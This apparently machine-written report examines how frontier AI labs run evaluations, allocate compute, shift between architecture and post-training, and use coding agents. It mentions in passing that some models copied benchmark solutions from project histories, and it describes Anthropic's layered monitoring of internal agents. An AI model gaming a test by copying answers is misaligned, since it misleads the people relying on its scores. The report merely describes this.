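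These rates may be too low, since nobody in either review examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed. However, an independent audit of every task, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% were unsolvable. The two results may be consistent, because OpenAI also counted tests that are too easy to pass.

The best published score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the successes were on broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these successes, and memorised or copied solutions could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

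The audits are good evidence that maintaining a test takes skill. The original reviewers were experts, yet they missed faults that a larger group later found by studying where models failed. In the second audit, OpenAI's engineers reported that tests failed to catch incomplete solutions in 9.4% of the benchmark, while its agents reported this fault in 4.1%. Spotting it requires imagining a wrong solution that would pass.

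### Who does the work

There is little public evidence about evaluation teams. GPT-4's credits list more people under evaluation than under any other area, but don't show how much time each person spent on it. Anthropic credits its study of infrastructure noise to "several teams working on evaluations for coding agents", without giving their size. If several teams work on coding alone, the company's total evaluation staff may be large, though some of those teams could have only two or three people.

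Staff outside dedicated evaluation teams also do this work. OpenAI's job posting for an engineer on its largest reinforcement learning runs lists tracing failures through the evaluation software as one of the duties. The developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first relied on feedback from employees and users. They later added tests for narrow matters, such as concise answers and file edits, and then for harder ones, such as whether the agent overcomplicates its solutions. Alongside these tests, they monitor the released product and run experiments that compare versions on real users.

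Much of the checking may not appear in staff numbers. Selecting the tasks for SWE-bench Verified took 5,097 reviews, auditing the benchmark later took at least 828, and auditing SWE-bench Pro took another 1,430. If each review took half an hour, the total would be about 3,700 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one engineer. OpenAI says it "worked with" the engineers who did the reviews, which suggests that many were outsiders. A survey of OpenAI's own staff would not include their hours or those of the contractors who build training environments.

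## Choosing experiments and coordinating teams

A good evaluation shows which of two small models did better. Staff then have to decide whether to include the change that improved it in the next large training run, where it must work alongside other people's changes. Testing the change also uses chips that other people want. Labs have published little about how they make these decisions, so most of the evidence comes from interviews and estimates of computing budgets.

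### From an idea to the recipe

No frontier lab appears to have published its full procedure for accepting a change. The procedure below combines Reflection's ladder of test models with researchers' remarks and ordinary software practice.

Suppose a researcher thinks a new optimizer (the rule that uses gradients to adjust the parameters) would speed up training. She trains one small model with it and one without, and finds a compute efficiency of 1.06, which could be luck. If a lab tests 100 useless changes and the random error has a standard deviation of 3%, about five will appear to gain 5% or more. Probably none of those five would show such a gain again in a second test, which is one reason to repeat the test at larger sizes.

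She also has to check how the change interacts with others. Two changes that each have an efficiency of 1.10 should give 1.21 together if their effects are independent, but might give only 1.12 if both fix the same problem. Ten changes allow 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test. Staff can instead train once with all ten and then once with each change removed, which takes 11 runs. But removing either of the two overlapping changes would then lower efficiency by only about 2%, so both would look nearly worthless even though together they raise it by 12%.

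Colleagues review her code and her results. If they are convinced, she asks for enough chips to run a larger test, and whoever allocates the chips compares her request with everyone else's. If the larger test succeeds, she merges her code into the shared training program. Engineers can merge a change but leave it switched off, so someone still has to decide whether the next large run will use it. According to OpenAI's job posting for reinforcement learning infrastructure, a team makes such decisions for the company's final reinforcement learning run.

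The GPT-4.5 team described a much larger version of this process in its 2025 talk. Work began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster was coming. Staff did large "de-risking" runs to test the features they wanted, and wrote a long plan for both the machine learning and the computer systems. They launched the final run with unresolved problems because fixing more of them would have meant delaying it.

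### Why a gain can vanish at scale

A change can help a small model and harm a large one if it lowers the loss at first but makes further computing power less useful. Suppose the old recipe reaches a loss of 2 + C^−0.10 and the new one reaches 2 + 0.95C^−0.09, where C is computing power relative to the smallest test. The new recipe's compute efficiency is then 1.67 × C^−0.1:

| Computing power | Compute efficiency of the new recipe |
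|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |

The new recipe looks far better than the old one in the smallest test, but it is worse with 1,000 times the computing power. The average of the first three results would still look excellent, so staff need to look at the trend.

The speedup from a better optimizer can shrink as models grow. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers and tuned each one carefully, because a badly tuned baseline makes its rivals look better. The best alternatives to AdamW, the usual choice, trained models with 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. If the gain kept falling at that rate, it would be about 2.5% at 14 billion parameters, which Reflection would treat as noise. This is an extrapolation,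 however, and Moonshot has trained far larger models with a version of Muon, one of the optimizers that did well in the comparison.

A method can also fail on small models but work on larger ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A lab that required a gain at every model size would have rejected it.

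In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a related reason for doing large runs, which is that they are partly experiments themselves. Researchers can't be sure which improvements will stop following the predicted curve, so a lab that does only small experiments may drift towards methods that don't scale.

### Deciding who gets the chips

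One of Forethought's interviewees said computing power already limited research, because a backlog of experiments was waiting to run. Douglas guessed that ten times as much computing power would make Google's Gemini programme about five times faster. He also said every pre-training team has to choose between using chips for research and using them to scale up its best recipe.

Ranking queued experiments takes judgement about what staff are likely to learn from each. Suppose one experiment needs 1,000 GPU-hours and has a 50% chance of finding a 2% gain, while another needs 10,000 GPU-hours and has a 10% chance of finding a 20% gain. The small experiment has five times the expected gain per GPU-hour, but a lab that always chose by that measure might never try the large one. The probabilities are also guesses, usually made by people who want their own experiment to run.

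The five interviewees disagreed widely about how much labs could gain from better choices. They had to imagine a company in which 30 AI copies of each employee worked 30 times as fast as a human. One thought that allocating people and chips better would speed up a project by 5%, while another put the speedup at 10 to 100 times. A third said it didn't matter very much. One researcher argued that competent people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing them well would matter a lot. Five people's answers about a hypothetical company can't settle how much labs would gain.

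Staff also need a common measure of success. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, which is essentially pre-training loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that this leaves out post-training and that scores depend on the tokenizer and the data. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values, despite almost three years of progress between them. A lab that ranked every proposal by log-perplexity would give post-training researchers very few chips.

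An AI agent working on a benchmark may have to choose between its own experiments, but it doesn't have to show that they should be given chips ahead of another team's.

### Experiments and final runs

The best-known estimate of how a frontier lab divides its computing power covers OpenAI in 2024. Press reports, based on documents shown to investors, gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research spending in 2024 and $5 billion for research and development in total. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of that total.

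The exact percentage is uncertain. Epoch AI's low values for GPT-4.5's number of chips, training time and price per chip-hour together give a cost of about $130 million for the final run, and its high values give $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. We can therefore be much more confident that final runs took a minority of the money than that they took 10%.

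Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before listing on the stock exchange:

| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
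| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies behind the frontier can copy what works and skip many experiments, so they might be expected to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Excluding Hailuo's final runs lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

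The remaining money paid for experiments, but also for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These shares measure spending rather than calculations performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, as staff wait between runs or debug failed jobs. If final runs took 10% of spending at 40% utilisation, and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the calculations.

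Utilisation is uncertain even for final runs. Denain and Wu put it at 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. At the lower range, the same amount of reinforcement learning would cost more, which would raise the final runs' share.

Newer figures are larger but less detailed. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that at most 27% went to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion (66%) to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't separate spending on experiments from spending on final training runs, and describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

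Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing for 2026 at about $50 billion, around seven times its 2024 total, which includes customer use. The earlier 10% figure may therefore no longer hold.

### Safety's share in one week

Anthropic has published a different division of computing power, between safety work and the rest of AI research and development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things that labs should report. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's figure for safety, about 6% of computing power, covers the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 and includes alignment, interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations.

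Anthropic calls the figure conservative. The Indian Express's *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* explains that the company counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. The true share could be higher, but there is no way to tell how much higher without knowing how much work did both equally.

One week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of research computing power, and a training run that uses 40 units then finishes. If the freed chips are used to serve customers, safety's share of the remaining research rises to 10%, even though safety researchers have no more computing power than before. Safety's share is also smaller when measured against all computing power, not just research. If research took about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing power that week, as it did of spending in the first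 half of the year, safety work used about 4% of the total. These percentages don't measure staff time.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that no classification can cleanly separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. They want a definition that could be used to limit AI progress, so they would rather count too much as capability work than too little. Anthropic's rule for mixed projects also errs toward counting work as capability work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors check regular reports of how companies use their chips. His example categories are AI research and development, safety research and serving outside customers. Companies would have to divide the first category further to show how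 much of their chip use goes to experiments.

### What coordination produces

Coordination often sounds like meetings, but it also leaves behind code, plans and records that others use.

| Product | Purpose | Public example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Lets many people work on one training program | Google's posting for someone to improve shared tools and guide researchers through the code |
| Run plan | Sets out what a run will include and what must be ready | The GPT-4.5 team's plan for machine learning and systems |
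| Priority list | Puts experiments in order | A spreadsheet that one of Owen's interviewees kept |
| Launch decision | Weighs known problems against delay | The start of GPT-4.5's training with problems unresolved |
| Incident review | Explains a failure and what should change | OpenAI's reports on unexpected model behaviour |

Most of these examples show only that the product exists. We don't have, for instance, a frontier lab's priority list or the minutes of a launch meeting. Incident reviews are becoming easier to find. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and said it would publish more regularly, according to The Indian Express.

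Douglas said that a code base that supports many researchers tends to be complex, and that someone working alone could test ideas much faster. But teams that build their own code may duplicate each other's work, as French-Owen's account of several OpenAI libraries for the same job suggests.

### Overhead or technical work?

No public source measures how much time a frontier lab's staff spend on meetings, writing and review. Owen's study did not time these activities, and labs have not yet built the time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues propose. The remaining evidence is anecdotal. One of Forethought's interviewees worried that extra researchers might mainly create work for each other through code review, as happens in ordinary companies.

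On one view, most of this is overhead that a smaller group could avoid. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that with each colleague. A group of 20 then has 610 hours a week left for other work, and a group of 60 has only 20 hours more. Labs need fewer of these conversations because they divide into teams, but the teams still have to talk to each other. In the GPT-4.5 talk, a team member guessed that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which suggests that a large staff isn't always necessary.

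Better tools might also help reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective test in which an automated tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That would save reviewers some work, but the test covered a product, not a training run, and checking code for bugs is easier than judging whether an experiment supports a change to the training recipe.

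The reply is that labs have to coordinate because their staff share chips and are building one model. If the data team lengthens the training texts, the infrastructure team may have to divide the model differently to fit it in memory, which can slow training and leave fewer chips for experiments. Someone has to understand all these effects to decide whether the longer texts are worth it. The GPT-4 example doesn't refute this, because those five to ten people would already have the software and know the recipe, and much of the original work was finding out what to include in that recipe.

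I think the reply is right about decisions and weaker about meetings.

One very capable person doing all the work wouldn't need status updates or another team's approval, but would still have to test how changes interact, decide which experiments to run first and choose when to launch. Replacing staff with AI agents wouldn't remove all communication. In an Anthropic safety project that The Next Web describes, nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings through a common forum.

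## From architecture research to data, infrastructure and post-training

People in the field often say that frontier labs have moved away from inventing model architectures. An architecture is the layout of the calculations inside a model, such as how it relates one token to another. The claim can mean at least three things:

- Labs spend fewer staff hours on architecture.
- Architecture contributes less of the improvement in models.
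- Labs publish less about architecture.

Each of these could be true without the others. Two engineers might spend a month on a design that halves the cost of running a model, while fifty people spend a year on data that barely helps. A lab that stops publishing may seem to have given up architecture research even if it has hired more people to do it.

Even "fewer staff hours" could mean a lower total or a smaller share. If a lab grows from 100 technical staff to 1,000 and its architecture group grows from 20 to 60, three times as many people work on architecture, but their share of technical staff falls from 20% to 6%.

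### How much the designs have changed

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The model caches data about earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it, and this cache normally grows with the length of the text.

Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that models from 2024 and 2025 still look very similar to GPT-2, from 2019. Developers changed how the model encodes each token's position, let groups of attention calculations share cached data, and replaced the activation function. They also reuse each other's designs. For example, the *Mellum2* team started by shrinking a Qwen3 model while keeping its proportions.

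The picture is less clear for 2026:

| Model | Year | Attention | Feed-forward part | Links between layers |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | To all earlier tokens | One block for every token | Each layer adds its output to a running total |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | To all earlier tokens, with a compressed cache | Mixture of experts | As in GPT-2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | To compressed groups of tokens, in some layers only to selected groups | Mixture of experts, with minor changes from V3 | Several running totals, mixed in a way that keeps them stable |
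| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Linear attention in three of every four layers | Mixture of experts that uses 16 of 896 experts | Each layer chooses which earlier layers to draw on |

All four are still stacks of attention and feed-forward layers, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, have replaced both the attention mechanism and the links between layers, which had changed little for years. MiniMax M2.5, one of ten open releases from early 2026 covered in Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), kept a plain form of attention, according to a reader's comment on the article.

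### What the new designs save

A mixture of experts lets a large model respond as quickly as a smaller one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* found that such a model with up to about 15 billion parameters could respond as quickly as Qwen2.5-7B, which has about half as many. Using two experts per token instead of eight made the model about 1.5 times faster but substantially reduced its quality.

Compressed and sparse attention mainly save work on long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that merge cached entries and read only the most relevant ones, alternating with layers that compress the cache much more heavily but read all of it. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computing power per new token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. These are DeepSeek's own estimates, for a text length at which attention requires especially heavy computation. Part of the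 saving comes from storing and processing numbers at lower precision.

DeepSeek's next model shrank the cache further. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, its layers share cached data, and its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. A million tokens therefore take 0.89 gigabytes. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token, which would come to about 390 gigabytes. The new model also nearly halves the computing power needed to read a prompt. Its upper 20 layers take most of their cached data directly from the output of the lower 20, so most prompt tokens can skip much of the upper half.

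Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) gives the basic update as

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,

where the model computes the vectors k_t and v_t from the current token, and adds their product to the memory S. The memory stays the same size however long the text is, but it can't keep every detail, so developers usually retain some layers of ordinary attention. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses linear attention in three of every four attention layers. Only the fourth adds to the cache, so the cache is about a quarter of the size it would be if all the layers used ordinary attention.

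It is harder to say how much this improves training. Moonshot claims in its announcement of the model (Kimi, 2026) that it has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, which is unrelated to the K2 Team's models. But that figure combines the effects of the new attention, the new links between layers, sparser experts, and better data and training recipes, so an outsider can't tell how much of it comes from architecture.

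New optimizers also save computing power, though they change how a model learns rather than its architecture. The best ones in Wen and colleagues' 2025 comparison made training 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast. Changing the optimizer may also make training more stable. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot modified the Muon optimizer to prevent instability, then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. If the modification was responsible, it also spared the on-call engineers a lot of work.

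### Why a new architecture needs new infrastructure

A design that needs fewer operations can still run slowly if chips handle those operations badly. An early form of Kimi's linear attention included a number that could grow too large for low-precision arithmetic, so the software had to use a slower method for some of the calculation. Kimi's developers changed the formula to suit the chip, which raised hardware utilisation by an order of magnitude, according to a set of third-party research notes titled *Kimi K3*.

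The rest of the software has to change too. For V4, DeepSeek's engineers wrote a kernel that runs the experts while data is still moving between chips, a new way to divide long texts among chips, and a system for storing several kinds of cache on disk. They also removed a limit on how many machines each token's experts could be spread across, so they had to redesign the parallelism to keep training fast.

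Serving a model to users raises similar problems. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that popular serving programs such as vLLM were designed mainly around ordinary attention and its cache. Kimi K3's linear attention made it harder to reuse work on prompts that begin with the same text, so Moonshot contributed new code to vLLM. Linear attention can also create a new bottleneck. *SketchSSM* (2026) found that it took 42–75% of the time to generate each token in three hybrid models handling as many simultaneous requests as fit in memory. Each linear attention layer has to read and update a separate memory for every request.

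Infrastructure can also determine which architecture a team chooses. The Mellum2 team used 64 experts because that was the most that would fit in GPU memory. A simpler method of balancing work between experts did as well or slightly better in short tests, but the team postponed switching until other software supported it as well as the existing one. The title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) indicates that the optimizer also affects balancing.

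A count of staff hours would therefore depend heavily on how the lab classified this work. If an engineer spends three months writing kernels for a new form of attention, a manager could record the time as architecture or infrastructure. A lab could seem to have moved from one to the other without anyone changing what they do. (Coding agents complicate the count further, since Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of its team's kernel optimisation late in development.)

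### The growth of reinforcement learning

The case for a shift to post-training is strongest from late 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. They attribute all the gains in these flagship models over 18 months to post-training and more computing power for reinforcement learning. But this is an outside account, and it doesn't show what OpenAI's pre-training researchers were doing at the time. They may have been working on architectures that OpenAI hadn't released yet.

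Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, a smaller developer that makes a coding tool, disclosed using more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, concludes that post-training now uses more computing power than pre-training at frontier labs. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Reflection's figures also suggest that reinforcement learning used more computing power than pre-training, but the K2 Team reports the opposite for its largest model.

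No one outside the labs can measure the overall trend well. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* says there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable growth rate, and Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* says the data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited.

More reinforcement learning could also make architecture research more valuable. During this training, a model generates huge numbers of long attempts at tasks, and *Every Attention Matters* (2025) says generation speed is often a critical bottleneck. DeepSeek gives a related reason for redesigning its attention mechanism: agents repeatedly read long inputs. A lab that moves computing power to post-training may therefore need more architecture research to use it efficiently.

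### Where the efficiency gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions made pre-training more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that better methods reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers first ran ablations on a small transformer, changing one component at a time. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older model it replaced. Multiplied together, the separate gains would have been a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined gain was 7.9 because the improvements overlapped.

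They then trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They also tested an early-style transformer without the main improvements made since 2017. By contrast, those improvements helped by roughly the same factor at every size.

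Extending these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gave the following estimates:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---:|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
| Using more training text relative to the model's size | 3.7× |
| Other changes | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Gains like these multiply, so the researchers compared their logarithms. On that basis, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

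This complicates both sides of the argument. The largest gain by far came from an architecture, but labs could keep getting more out of it just by training larger models. An architecture can therefore produce large gains in a year when nobody does architecture research. The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Measured against an LSTM, a transformer with a mixture of experts appears to gain about 63% a year as computing budgets grow, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer is constant at about 2×.

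The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations while the extrapolation extended to 10^23. The estimated total gain in that version was over 20,000× at 10^23 operations, compared with 3,360× at 1.3 × 10^22 in the current one. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25%, the first two changes still accounted for most of the gains, so the share from those changes is more certain than the total. The researchers didn't test data, took their figure for mixtures of experts from other studies, and stopped at 2023, so the study can't show what the attention designs of 2026 contribute.

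In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the effect of data directly. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

This is good evidence that data mattered more in small models, but the test left out much of what architecture research is for. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, about one four-millionth of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Every model read texts of at most 2,048 tokens, and compressed attention saves little at that length. Patel and Han argue that better models were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computing power usable at all. They also suspect that careful filtering helps large models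 less, because large models have room to learn from lower-quality text.

### Open and closed developers

The leading open developers are not publishing less about architecture. The report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about nine pages on architecture and seven on post-training methods, not counting the test results. In 2026, the Qwen Team published a whole paper on the design of its Qwen3.8-Next architecture.

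The claim about gains is partly right. DeepSeek attributes V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to data and environments, but much of the reduction in its running costs to architecture. Open developers now seem to rely mainly on data and post-training to make models more capable, and on architecture to make them affordable to run on long texts. Architecture can also help make models more capable, because a model that costs less to run can be trained on more tasks for the same money.

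We can't tell whether open developers spend fewer hours on architecture, because none of these reports records staff time. The share of time spent on architecture has probably fallen where post-training teams have grown quickly, but that is a guess.

Secrecy makes some of the three claims harder to check than others. OpenAI clearly publishes less about the architecture of its flagship models than it used to, since it described GPT-2's design and withheld GPT-4's. It is much harder for outsiders to judge how much OpenAI gains from architecture. They can see a model's price, speed and scores, but a price cut could come from a new form of attention, better chips or a smaller profit margin.

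Evidence about how staff at closed labs spend their hours is weaker still. The GPT-4 credits list fewer people under optimization and architecture than under data, and Anthropic has advertised a pre-training job that includes architecture research. These sources show that closed labs do architecture research, but not whether they do less of it than before. Measuring a change would require staff records from at least two dates that classify work spanning architecture and infrastructure, such as kernels, in the same way.

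## How coding agents change what staff do

Most of the public evidence on how AI agents change the work at a frontier lab comes from Anthropic, which has published several sets of figures about its own staff since 2025. The figures measure different things, so they don't form a single series, but they suggest that staff now write much less code and spend more time choosing, specifying and checking work.

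### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed logs from Claude Code (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. The most common daily use was debugging (55% of respondents), followed by having Claude explain existing code (42%) and adding new features (37%).

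More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They gave Claude tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check, and kept design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. They also kept some very short tasks, because explaining the background to Claude could take longer than doing the work.

Some people spent more time on a task when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever but dangerous, and said that only someone with experience would have noticed the danger. Other staff worried that they would lose this kind of skill if they wrote less code themselves.

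Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. This included data dashboards, documentation and exploratory projects that would have taken too long by hand. Since Claude assisted with 59% of their work, this extra work was about 16% of everything they did. If their total output rose by 50%, their output excluding this extra work rose by only about 26% (1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26). This rough calculation relies on averages of people's own estimates, but it shows how a productivity figure can include a lot of low-priority work.

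Anthropic recruited respondents through internal channels and direct outreach, so keen users of Claude may have been more likely to take part. Respondents came from product teams as well as research. The survey couldn't show what people did with the time they saved, and an estimate of the work mix would need that information.

Judging by the logs, staff were already delegating more. In six months, the number of actions Claude Code usually took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of its use, although staff said they mostly kept such work for themselves.

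### From writing code to reviewing it

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The institute, part of the company, warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

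When staff produce more code, they also have more to review. An engineer who spent three hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 24 hours a week to read eight times as much at the same speed. The institute expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change before it is merged.

Agents have also taken over some debugging and experimentation. In one case, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a brief description of the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the institute estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

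In another case, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic picked both examples, so they show what agents can do but not how often agents succeed.

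The institute says that people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To test whether Claude is catching up, the institute's staff found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had made a bad choice, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This is evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers, because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

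### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. Claude led 26% of the work (level 4 on Epoch AI's scale) in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint reports that none of the work had reached level 5. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so about two-thirds was at level 3, and close collaboration was still much more common than delegation.

Claude also did the rating. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude studied how staff had carried out tasks sampled from July's records, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Many cases must be hard to classify. Suppose an engineer asks Claude why a job is slow, and Claude finds the cause and writes a fix. The engineer rejects the fix and suggests another approach, which Claude carries out. One rater might call this level 4, because Claude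 did most of the task from a single request, while another might call it level 3, because the engineer made the key decision. A rater who tends to choose level 4 in such cases could raise the 26% considerably without changing the 90%. To check for this, Anthropic would need several staff members to rate the same tasks independently, since they might disagree with each other as well as with Claude.

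Supervision has changed as the number of agents has grown. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitoring system checks every action before it takes effect. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. This monitoring is for safety, and engineers still check their own agents' work. But the monitoring creates jobs that hardly existed when a person typed each command, such as deciding what the monitors should flag and investigating the few cases they escalate.

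### Amdahl's law

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the overall gain. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speedup of the whole job:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 32 hours writing code and running experiments, and 8 hours choosing experiments and judging the results. If agents make the coding and running ten times faster, they take 3.2 hours. The week's work then takes 11.2 hours, so she is 3.6 times as fast. Even if the coding and running took no time, she would still need the other 8 hours, so she would be only five times as fast.

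| Share of work that gets faster | Speedup if that part is 2× faster | If 10× faster | If it takes no time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |

Choosing and judging used to take 20% of her time and now take 71% (8 of the 11.2 hours). If she fills the rest of the week with more projects of the same kind, she will spend about 29 hours a week choosing and judging. A job can therefore become mostly judgement even if each decision takes as long as before.

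The formula leaves out any extra work the agents create. If checking their output takes her another 4 hours, the total rises to 15.2 hours and the speedup falls to 2.6. It also treats the two parts as separate, although a researcher with fast agents may try five ideas instead of spending a day deciding which is best. That saves her time but uses more chips, which other people may be waiting for. A training run that needs three days of computing still takes three days unless the agents make the code faster.

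### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models overall. METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They had access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff, according to extracts quoted by thezvi.

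METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

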